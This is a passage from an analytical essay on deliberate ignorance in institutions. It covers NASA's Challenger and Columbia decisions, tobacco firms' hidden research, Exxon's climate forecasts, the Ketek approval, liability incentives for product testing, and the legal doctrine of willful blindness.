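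Marshall's managers objected to Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. George Hardy said he was appalled by it, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their case until they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

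Lund later told the Rogers Commission that he had always had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that evening he and his colleagues had tried to prove the boosters would fail, and couldn't. "I should have detected that, but I did not," he said. His testimony closely matches Alfred Mele's theory that people demand more proof of whichever conclusion would be worse for them, often without noticing.

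The officials who could have stopped the launch were not told of Thiokol's objection. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were a matter for his level of management and that his level had settled it. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials all said they had not known of the objection. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

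### The flights nobody counted

Much of the argument that evening was about whether cold had contributed to the damage. Boisjoly pointed to the launch at 53°F, which had leaked the most soot. Someone replied that a launch at 75°F had leaked too. The managers compared only the seven flights with O-ring damage, which had launched at between 53°F and 75°F and showed no clear trend. When the undamaged flights are included, the data show that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

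| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random draw from the 24. The chance that such a draw would include the four coldest is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after the accident. Even so, every launch below 65°F had damaged a ring, and the forecast for Challenger was nearly 40 degrees colder than that.

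Thiokol and NASA had all the records they needed for this comparison, but the Commission found that neither had made it. It is hard to attribute the omission to a motive, because the engineers who wanted to stop the launch had the most to gain from the full table and did not draw it up either. When Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly for numbers, he said he had none beyond those on the charts. The omission looks like an honest mistake on the night before the launch, when there were only a few hours to prepare. It is less excusable over the year after the earlier launch at 53°F, when both organisations knew that temperature might matter.

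### One in 100 or one in 100,000

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer who studied past launches had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman considered roughly 1 in 50 a fair figure for mature designs. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

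Feynman thought officials had misread their near misses. The erosion on one flight had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because nobody designed the beam to crack. He wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion. He offered two explanations for the figure of 1 in 100,000 and did not choose between them. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

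Feynman found the same decline in standards in the shuttle's main engines, where inspectors had stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure and counted only a broken one. He found no such decline in the flight software, which a separate group tested as a suspicious customer would. The programmers worked for the same agency under the same launch schedule, so pressure from above cannot fully explain what happened with the boosters.

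### Foam on Columbia's wing

After Challenger, NASA grounded the fleet for 32 months. It redesigned the booster joint to include a third O-ring and heaters, gave crews a way to bail out in gliding flight, and set up a safety office whose head reported to the agency's administrator. Safety staff inside the shuttle programme still depended on it for funding. Seventeen years after Challenger, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that these staff often accepted critical risks without evidence, even when they had the tools to assess them.

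According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January. It hit the heat-resistant carbon panels on the front edge of the left wing. The foam weighed 1.67 pounds and was travelling at more than 500 miles an hour, according to Spaceflight Now. As Columbia returned on 1 February, superheated air entered through the hole the foam had made and destroyed the wing.

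Two flights earlier, foam from the same part of the tank had dented the cover of an electronics box on a booster, and at the next readiness review officials had classed the problem as an accepted risk. NASA's engineers saw the new strike on film the day after the launch, but no camera had a clear view of it. Over the next few days they made three requests for pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. In the third, Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, asked whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

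His team wanted pictures because its calculations were unreliable. Its computer model, Crater, was meant for debris of about three cubic inches, and this foam was hundreds of times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tiles' tougher inner layer. For the carbon panels, they used a formula based on ice, which predicted a hole if debris struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of their scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not break through because foam is lighter than ice.

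Two managers approached the Defense Department about pictures, Lambert Austin on 21 January and Wayne Hale the next morning. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None did, and she never asked Rocha's team. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of Hale's call.

Besides the missing requirement, Ham was concerned that turning the shuttle towards the cameras would interrupt its experiments. Managers also said that earlier pictures had been poor. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham added that they could do nothing about any damage they saw. The Board found no sign that anyone had asked how good the pictures would be or what they would cost.

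That July, Ham told reporters that no formal request for pictures had ever reached her and that she had accepted the engineers' analysis (Spaceflight Now, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, 2003). CBS News reported that Rocha had apparently not asked for the pictures at a crucial meeting and later regretted his silence.

### "Not much we can do about it"

Ham had already told her team on 21 January that there was "not much we can do about it", though nobody had established this. If it was true, pictures could not have helped the crew, and declining them to save time and money was at least defensible. But a colleague had just told her at the same meeting that engineers were studying what they could do about any damage. Rocha's e-mail that afternoon listed possibilities, such as using sun and shade to control the wing's temperature in orbit and choosing a gentler path for re-entry.

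After the accident, the Board asked NASA what it could have done had it known about the hole. NASA's engineers judged a rescue challenging but feasible. Another shuttle, Atlantis, was already being prepared for its next mission, and crews working around the clock might have launched it by 10 February. Columbia's astronauts could have made their supplies last until about 15 February. The plan left no room for a serious delay, and it would have launched a second crew with a fuel tank that might also shed foam. NASA also considered having the astronauts patch the wing with materials on board, but rated that option high risk.

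Both plans depended on finding the damage early, so the belief that nothing could be done made them less likely to work. In Bénabou's model, people may avoid a warning because they dread a fate they cannot change, but Ham's messages show little dread. Spaceflight Now's *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (2003) concluded from the meeting transcripts that she and other managers did not believe foam could break the wing.

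Ham's e-mails make that belief harder to excuse. On 21 January she read the reasoning NASA had used to keep flying the shuttle after the earlier foam loss, and wrote to her superior that it "was lousy then and still is". The next morning, after NASA had withdrawn the request for pictures, she asked Austin and another manager whether they could say that foam was too light ever to endanger the shuttle. Austin's reply that afternoon began with "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the places where a strike could be most serious. Ham still did not ask for the pictures. According to the Board, she had turned her attention to the next mission, which NASA would have had to postpone if the reasoning about foam proved unsound.

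### Trivers and Vaughan

The biologist Robert Trivers argues that NASA deceived itself. It had won funding for the shuttle by promising cheap, frequent and safe flights, and its leaders could sell that promise more convincingly if they believed it, so bad news had to be kept from them. In his account, the safety unit, which should have reported it to them, instead served to withhold it and to give an appearance of safety. Of the two senses of collective self-deception, this is the one that applies to the group itself, because NASA's departments acted like the parts of a divided mind and no individual official had to deceive himself.

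The sociologist Diane Vaughan published a long study of the Challenger launch decision in 1996. In her account, engineers found unexpected damage, tested it, judged it tolerable and wrote down why, which made the next case of damage look normal. She calls this the normalization of deviance. She stresses that the people involved were following NASA's rules, and does not think that anyone needed a motive to hide the danger. She attributes the silence between levels of the agency to "structural secrecy", which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a lack of communication within the agency's layers of administration.

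The early history of the O-rings supports Vaughan's account. Marshall openly gave its reasons for accepting the damage, with measurements, and even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions. The briefing of August 1985 fits less well with Trivers's account, because it brought the record of damage to headquarters, in enough detail, the Rogers Commission thought, to require a remedy before the next flight. The safety unit seems to have been absent rather than obstructive. The Commission called its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program", and noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety officer to the teleconference.

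Trivers better explains why the errors made the shuttle look safer than it was. The briefing for headquarters omitted temperature, the readiness reviews omitted the constraint, and the managers' estimate of the risk was a thousandth of the engineers'. Random communication errors should sometimes have made the shuttle look more dangerous than it was. The reversal on 27 January is also hard to describe as rule-following, since Thiokol's managers abandoned their usual standard of proof when an important customer was displeased. Vaughan's account explains how the damage became familiar, but this evidence suggests that a wish to launch influenced how managers handled the last warning. The evidence does not require Trivers's claim that the safety unit shielded senior management.

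The Board applied Vaughan's account to Columbia as well, and blamed both accidents partly on NASA's organisational system. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, so it is not independent support for her account. Still, much of her account fits Columbia. Years of harmless foam strikes had made foam seem safe, and Rocha's own team explained away its most alarming results.

Before the Challenger accident, Mulloy and Hardy listened to Thiokol's engineers for two hours and disputed what the evidence meant. Columbia is closer to willful ignorance, because Ham ended an attempt to collect evidence without speaking to the people who wanted it. Her remark about the "lousy" reasoning suggests that she had grounds for doubt, and the next mission gave her a reason to want a reassuring answer. But the record doesn't show that she feared what the pictures would reveal, and someone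 who was sure that the wing was sound might also have refused to interrupt the mission for them.

NASA did not launch another shuttle until July 2005. By then it had removed the foam ramp that broke off Columbia's tank and given crews a long boom with sensors to inspect the wings in orbit. It had also arranged for outside pictures of each flight and made plans to use a second shuttle for rescue. A new engineering and safety centre could investigate a problem without waiting for the shuttle programme to ask. On that first flight, new cameras filmed a large piece of foam breaking away from another part of the tank. It missed the shuttle, and NASA stopped launches for another year.

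## Tobacco and chemical companies: research not done, or kept out of reach

The shuttle's managers had strong reasons to want a true warning, because a mistake would kill colleagues and ground the fleet. A company whose product harms strangers decades later has more to fear from lawsuits, in which its own research can become the other side's best evidence. American cigarette makers were careful about where research on smoking took place, who ordered it and who kept the results. Lawsuits later forced them to release millions of pages of their files.

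In 1999 the American government sued the main cigarette makers and two industry bodies under a law against racketeering. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that they had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. A blog post, *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009), quotes her finding that over about fifty years different companies, at different times, "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. She found that they did so to maintain their public positions, protect themselves from smokers' lawsuits and avoid regulation. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the liability of all the companies, but not of the two industry bodies, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*.

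### A laboratory in Cologne

SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement* describes a rumoured understanding among the large American tobacco companies not to compete over health and not to do biological research, such as exposing animals to smoke, in their own laboratories. The best evidence for it is a 1968 memo in which Helmut Wakeham, a vice-president of Philip Morris, complained that some rivals were expanding their biological studies "in spite of previous arrangements within the tobacco industry". The memo suggests both that the understanding existed and that companies were breaking it.

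Doing no such research helped the company in court. A senior Philip Morris scientist explained that when the families of dead smokers sued, the company pleaded ignorance, saying that the industry knew of no link between cigarettes and illness and that the company's laboratories did no biological work. But without such research, the company learned of damaging results only when outsiders published them. Wakeham wanted Philip Morris to have its own data so that nobody could surprise it. Joseph Cullman, the chief executive, had serious reservations about a laboratory in the United States but accepted contract research in Europe, which he thought carried little risk.

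In 1970 Philip Morris bought INBIFO, a research institute in Cologne, through a Swiss subsidiary. Wakeham had recommended it as a place to do "things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Philip Morris chose INBIFO's studies, but a professor in Sweden, whom the subsidiary paid as a consultant, acted as go-between and passed on the results. In 1977 an executive reprimanded a researcher for suggesting that samples go straight to Cologne. The executive proposed using a dummy address there if the researcher would not accept the usual detour through Switzerland. Thomas Osdene, the professor's contact at Philip Morris, wrote himself a note that important letters should be sent to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

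In the early 1980s the institute, INBIFO, exposed rats to sidestream smoke, which drifts from the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke that people near a smoker inhale. It found that the smoke a smoker draws in had to be two to four times as concentrated to do the same damage. INBIFO produced more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989, but published no paper on the subject until 1994. During those years scientists and governments were arguing over whether secondhand smoke was dangerous.

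Ian Uydess, a former Philip Morris scientist, declared in 1996 that hardly anyone at the company had known about INBIFO. He described an "inner company" that shared results only with those who needed them. Many employees could therefore have said truthfully that they knew of no such research. Their ignorance was real, but other people had arranged it, as in Hyska's case of the uninformed spokeswoman.

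### Lawyers in the laboratory

Kessler's opinion describes at length research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed together. The Council for Tobacco Research, which the companies funded jointly, had a board of scientists to advise on its ordinary grants. Lawyers took part in its "Special Projects" and ran further accounts for paying researchers. One purpose was to develop expert witnesses for trials. Because American courts protect many communications between lawyers and their clients, a company could also try to keep a study from a plaintiff by treating it as legal work.

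The companies also worried about reports they already had. In 1985 Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, proposed boxing up biological studies as "deadwood" and sending them abroad, and advised the research department to make no notes about it. In 1990 Philip Morris asked its outside lawyers whether a court could obtain INBIFO's papers, and they said it could. During the government's case, eleven senior Philip Morris executives violated an order to preserve documents. According to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, Kessler barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million. The lost documents may have been harmless, but Wells's advice to make no notes is harder to explain as routine file management.

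Sometimes a company stopped the research altogether. Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, found in the early 1980s that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a common sign that a drug is addictive. He told Congress in 1994 that the company had made him withdraw a paper on the work and had then closed his laboratory. Its managers had read his results, so this was concealment, but closing the laboratory also stopped the company from learning more.

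### What the companies knew and what executives believed

Kessler accepted that evidence against smoking grew from 1953, but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. A tobacco executive could still have had honest doubts in 1955. Even before the report, however, the companies were acknowledging the growing evidence in private while denying it in public.

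The tobacco companies also hid facts that were not in doubt internally. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive and added, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine". The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* quotes Kessler's conclusion that the companies had known many of the facts about addiction and disease for at least 50 years. INBIFO's sidestream results are another example. By contrast, nobody knows what the abandoned studies would have found, which is part of why abandoning them helped the companies.

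Individual beliefs are harder to establish. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A lawyer's memo from 1963 proves that his company had been told otherwise, but not what each executive thought three decades later. In a 1970 memo to Cullman, Wakeham said the company was interested in evidence that smoking did not cause disease, but conceded that such evidence would be difficult, if not impossible, to find. That memo is better evidence of what he believed, because someone sincerely convinced that cigarettes were safe would have expected the search to succeed.

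The industry's public strategy could work whatever its spokesmen believed. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the Tobacco Institute, described it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to SourceWatch. Some executives may have come to believe the doubts they paid others to raise. For the companies as a whole, the evidence fits Lackey's example of a lying tobacco board better than self-deception, although they also kept many of their staff ignorant.

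### Exxon's accurate forecasts

The oil company Exxon researched a danger from its own products, and did it well. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, collected the projections that company scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the projections, depending on the method of comparison, were consistent with the warming that followed. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. The scientists dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and expected the human influence on temperature to become detectable around 2000.

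In public, the company stressed how little anyone knew. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone and says its understanding developed along with that of other scientists. In the company's defense, its researchers published much of their work in scientific journals, where outsiders could read it.

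The match between Exxon's projections and later temperatures does not by itself prove that the company was at fault, because a forecast that proves accurate may have been very uncertain when it was made. But the projections also agreed with those of independent scientists at the time, and Exxon's managers received a 1982 briefing on the greenhouse effect. The company had the evidence and understood it. Raymond may have persuaded himself that the models were worthless, but the company's research department was not willfully ignorant.

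### Ketek and the regulator

Regulators can gain from uncertainty too. Linsey McGoey argues this in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), using the history of Ketek, an antibiotic made by Aventis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was worried about the drug's effect on the liver and asked for a larger safety study. Aventis enrolled about 24,000 patients. The doctor who recruited the most patients, more than 400, fabricated data and later went to prison.

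FDA inspectors had found serious problems with the study before the agency's outside advisers met in January 2003. The agency presented the results to them without mentioning the problems, and later said it could not discuss a criminal investigation. The advisers recommended approval, and the FDA licensed Ketek in 2004, saying it had relied on other evidence, including reports from countries where the drug was already sold. After reports of liver failure in American patients, the agency withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses in 2007.

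McGoey argues that in such disputes doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to show who knew least. Aventis said it had not known about the fraud, but a woman who had monitored the study for a contractor told Congress that it had. The FDA benefited from uncertainty about the danger, since individual reports of liver failure rarely prove that a drug was the cause. The agency could defend its approval as a reasonable judgment as long as there was no clear answer, which might have shown that it had made a mistake. Its explanation about the criminal investigation may be true, and the need to keep an investigation secret is a respectable reason for silence, but it does less to justify showing the advisers the study at all.

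### Immunity for ignorance

The tobacco companies discovered that concealing a study is risky because it can leak, and a company avoids that risk if it never does the study. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argues that American law gives manufacturers a reason not to test. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must show that the chemical can cause the disease, which usually requires research that victims cannot afford and that the government seldom does for them. According to Wagner, a manufacturer that does no research can therefore generally avoid liability, while one that tests may produce the evidence that ruins it. Even exemplary testing does not reliably protect it from lawsuits.

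Wagner excludes questions that science cannot answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need about six million rodents. They also cannot ethically poison people to see how they react. But much uncertainty is preventable. The National Research Council, which advises the American government, identified 33 laboratory tests that together give a rough idea of a chemical's dangers, and one or two tests are enough for a first screening.

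In 1984 the Council estimated how much was known about different kinds of chemicals.

| Type of substance | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 76% |

Cost cannot easily explain these figures. A test costs about the same however much of a chemical a company sells, so tests on bestsellers should be easier to afford. Yet companies tested high-volume chemicals no more often than others. Drugs and pesticides, which generally needed tests and official approval before sale, had much better testing records. More than a decade later, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that the most basic safety facts were still missing for most of the important chemicals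 in American commerce.

Some of this ignorance can be explained without fear of lawsuits. Customers tend to assume that products are safe, so they rarely reward a company for testing, and competitors can use its results for free. Wagner also cites a study of nine companies, which found design work so divided that managers could wrongly assume someone else had checked a product's safety. These explanations suggest negligence or ordinary thrift. Wagner shows that manufacturers had a motive to remain ignorant, but proving that a particular company acted on it would take evidence such as a cancelled study or a lawyer's advice.

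### A duty to report without a duty to look

Chemical regulation has the same gap. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. But the Act contains no general duty to test, so a company that wants to sell a new chemical needs to submit only the safety data it already has, which may be none.

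The EPA can demand tests in particular cases, but for four decades it generally had to issue a formal rule first and show that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. It therefore often needed some data on a chemical before it could demand more. In 2016 Congress allowed the agency to order tests more directly and required it to decide on the risk of each new chemical, but still did not require every manufacturer to test.

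DuPont's experience illustrates the effect. The company used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, and in 1981 it found evidence in blood samples that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty to settle the EPA's claims that it had withheld this and other information. If it had never taken the blood samples, it would have had no evidence of the transfer to report.

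Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, finds the same fault in environmental law more widely. The law does not require companies to assess the harm they may do, and it penalises them with further regulation when they assess it voluntarily.

### What a test is worth

In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell model companies that can pay to learn how risky their products are. If companies are not liable for harm, requiring them to disclose what they learn helps consumers use that information, but it also discourages companies from learning it, because they can no longer withhold bad news. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing but lets companies hide the worst results. Which rule is better depends on which effect is larger.

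An invented example makes the effect clear. A test costs a company 1 and has a probability of 0.1 of finding that its product is dangerous. If the company must disclose the danger, it loses 50 in sales. If the result is clean, it can advertise the fact and earn an extra 2. Compared with not testing, the test is worth

−1 + (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 50) = −4.2,

so the company does not test. If it may stay silent without penalty, it avoids the loss of 50, and the test is worth

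−1 + (0.9 × 2) = +0.8.

The company now tests, but consumers hear about the result only if it is good. This works only if they cannot tell whether a silent company found a problem or never tested. If they knew that every company tested, they would assume that a silent one had found a problem, and silence would also reduce sales.

Suppose lawmakers keep silence legal but make companies pay if a hidden finding comes to light. Let h be the expected cost of hiding a danger. If h is below 50, the company will hide any danger it finds, so the test is now worth 0.8 − 0.1h. The company therefore tests and hides bad results if h is below 8, and does not test if h is between 8 and 50. If h is above 50, it would disclose any danger it found, but the test is then worth −4.2, so it again does not test. In this example, no penalty for hiding results can get the company both to test and to disclose a danger.

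A duty to test changes this by removing the company's option to stay ignorant, provided the penalty for skipping the test is large enough. If inspectors catch one skipped test in five, the fine has to exceed 21, since a one-in-five chance of a fine of 21 is an expected fine of 4.2. The company also needs a duty to disclose the results, or it will test as required and file the bad ones away.

### Making the company pay for the harm

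Another solution is strict liability, under which a company must pay for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless. In an earlier paper, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell showed that this can restore the incentive to learn, because a company that must pay for the harm anyway wants to know about it while it can still prevent it. Under a negligence rule, only careless companies pay, so the incentive depends on how the court judges carelessness. Ignorance is no defence if the court considers what a reasonable company would have found out. But if it considers only whether the company acted sensibly on what it knew, a company that learns less can meet that standard more easily.

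In the invented example, suppose a dangerous product would do 100 worth of harm, and disclosing the danger stops all sales before anyone is hurt. A company that does not test now expects to pay 0.1 × 100 = 10. Testing avoids that payment, so the test is worth −4.2 + 10 = +5.8, and the company tests even though it must disclose the result.

| Rule | Value of the test to the company | What it does |
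|---|---|---|
| Must disclose danger, not liable for harm | −4.2 | Does not test |
| May stay silent, not liable for harm | +0.8 | Tests and hides danger |
| May stay silent, hiding has an expected cost of 30 | −2.2 | Does not test |
| Must disclose danger, strictly liable for harm of 100 | +5.8 | Tests and discloses |
| Must disclose danger, strictly liable, can pay only 30 | −1.2 | Does not test |

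The last row shows what Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. A company cannot pay more than it has. If it will have only 30 left when the victims sue, perhaps because it has already paid its profits out to shareholders, its expected bill for not testing is 3, which is less than the 4.2 the test would cost. Any company that could pay less than 42 would make the same choice, whether the product would do 100 or 100 million worth of harm. Strict liability therefore works least well for catastrophic risks. A company's inability to pay can matter in practice. Johns-Manville, America's largest asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,000 lawsuits against it. Compulsory insurance can help by making more money available, but only up to the policy limit.

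Strict liability also leaves Wagner's original problem unsolved, because victims still have to prove what made them ill, even though they no longer have to prove carelessness. If only one victim in five can do so, the expected bill for not testing falls from 10 to 2, and the company again prefers ignorance. Wagner proposes shifting the burden of proof. If a manufacturer has not done basic safety tests, the court would presume that its product caused the harm unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. Wagner later argued, in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unknown, as well as disclose what they know.

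An insolvent company cannot pay full damages even if the burden of proof is shifted to it, which is a reason to require tests before anyone is exposed. But companies usually run or commission the required tests themselves, and may prefer methods that are unlikely to find harm. Drug law already required Aventis to provide evidence that Ketek was safe, and the company produced a study of 24,000 patients that the FDA could not trust.

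## When the law treats not knowing as knowing

Many laws punish only people who acted "knowingly", so a company that has arranged not to learn of a hazard can argue that it did not know. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, however, courts treat someone who strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as having known it. Judges developed the doctrine in cases involving innkeepers, smugglers and dealers in stolen goods. They have found it harder to apply to companies, where each employee may know only part of the truth. It is also poorly suited to dangers that are improbable but enormous.

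### From the back room to the border

The doctrine appeared in English law around 1860. In the classic example, an innkeeper believes his guests are gambling in the back room and arranges never to go in. In 1882 an American judge told a jury that nobody may close his eyes to every source of information and then "excuse his ignorance by saying that he does not see anything". The US Supreme Court traced this history in a 2011 opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) and noted that it had endorsed a similar idea in 1899.

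Judge Browning gave the doctrine its best-known American statement in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Jewell and a friend said that a stranger named Ray had approached them in a Tijuana bar, offered to sell them marijuana and, when they declined, offered $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He noticed an empty space in the trunk that he could not account for, but looked no further. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat.

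The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he did not actually know about the drugs, as long as his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. Nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the conviction. Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" many things they are not certain of. He also pointed out that many couriers can truthfully swear they never saw what they were carrying, and that if the law required certainty, a jury that believed them would have to acquit.

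Browning took his definition from the Model Penal Code, a draft statute that American lawmakers and courts often borrow from. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The exception remains in the Ninth Circuit's *Deliberate Ignorance*, the model instruction that federal judges in the western states can read to juries. Under this instruction, jurors cannot find that a defendant knew about drugs in his car if he actually believed there were none, or was merely careless or foolish. They can therefore convict a willfully ignorant courier, who suspects the truth and avoids it, but not one who has deceived himself into sincerely believing that the car is clean.

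Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented with three colleagues. He imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may intend to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent because he has no reason to think it contains drugs. Kennedy objected that the trial judge had told the jury that guilt required a purpose to avoid the truth, but not that it also required awareness of a high probability that drugs were present. Browning conceded that a more direct instruction would have been better, but thought the jury could infer the second requirement from what it had heard.

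### The copied fryer

In the US Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the hidden fact was a patent. SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool and patented it in the United States. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Because SEB had made that fryer for sale abroad, it carried no American patent markings.

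Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its fryer would infringe anyone's patent, but did not tell him that it had copied the design from SEB. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Sunbeam sold the copies for less than the original and began to take SEB's customers. SEB sued Sunbeam and later sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of the patent before Sunbeam told it of the lawsuit.

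SEB won all the same, by eight votes to one. Justice Samuel Alito surveyed the federal appeals courts and found that they agreed on two requirements for willful blindness:

1. the defendant himself thought it highly probable that the fact was true; and
2. he took deliberate steps to keep from finding out.

Pentalpha had researched the market and thought SEB's technology valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack American patent markings. The most damaging evidence was that Sham had not told the attorney who did the patent search about SEB's fryer. Alito could not "fathom what motive Sham could have had" for this, except to be able to deny knowledge later. Asked in court whether the attorney would have done better if he had known about the fryer, Sham said only that a patent search is not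 an easy job.

The lower court had also ruled for SEB, but its test was looser, requiring only that Pentalpha had been deliberately indifferent to a "known risk" that a patent existed. Alito rejected that test because a known risk may be much less than a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without making any effort to stay ignorant. He wanted to keep willful blindness clearly distinct from recklessness and negligence.

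| State of mind | What the person believes | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The fact is true | Goes ahead |
| Willful blindness | The fact is highly probable | Takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and goes ahead |
| Recklessness | There is a substantial and unjustified risk of it | Goes ahead |
| Negligence | Nothing, though he should have seen the risk | Goes ahead |

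If Sham had copied an obscure fryer and never thought about patents, he would at most have been negligent. If he had thought there might well be a patent and shipped the fryers without asking anyone, he would have been reckless. He was willfully blind because he thought a patent was highly likely and had his attorney search for one without telling the attorney that the fryer was a copy, which would have led the attorney to the patent.

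It is unclear whether the second requirement covers a person who deliberately fails to investigate. Alito wrote of "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, but one of the appeals court rulings he cited for the agreed test treats ignorance as deliberate if a person had strong grounds for suspicion and intentionally failed to investigate. An innkeeper who stays out of his back room has only failed to investigate, so courts that take "active" literally would acquit him.

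### Is the blind person as guilty as the one who knows?

Kennedy was the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, 35 years after *Jewell*. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and judges should not stretch a statute by analogy because two states of mind seem equally bad. He saw no need to do so here, since juries always have to infer what a defendant knew from what he did, and Sham's silence towards his attorney might itself show that he knew. Kennedy also objected that the Court seemed to be approving the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge, in a patent case where no criminal defence lawyers had argued the point.

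Kennedy and Alito differ less in practice than their argument suggests, because Kennedy accepted that a probable judgment can count as knowledge. They disagree about the courier or manufacturer who truly has not made up his mind. Kennedy would acquit him, while Alito would consider him close enough to knowing if he worked to stay undecided.

Kennedy also doubted the moral premise that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. A lawyer who arranges for a witness to lie seems worse than one who avoids finding out whether his client is lying. He cited the law professor Deborah Hellman, who argues that some blindness is justified. A defence lawyer who investigated every doubt about a client's story could hardly represent him, and the legal system depends on even the guilty having representation. On her view, how much blame a person deserves depends on why he stayed ignorant. People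 outside the law also choose ignorance for good reasons, such as an examiner who marks papers without seeing the names or a scientist who avoids knowing which patients received the drug.

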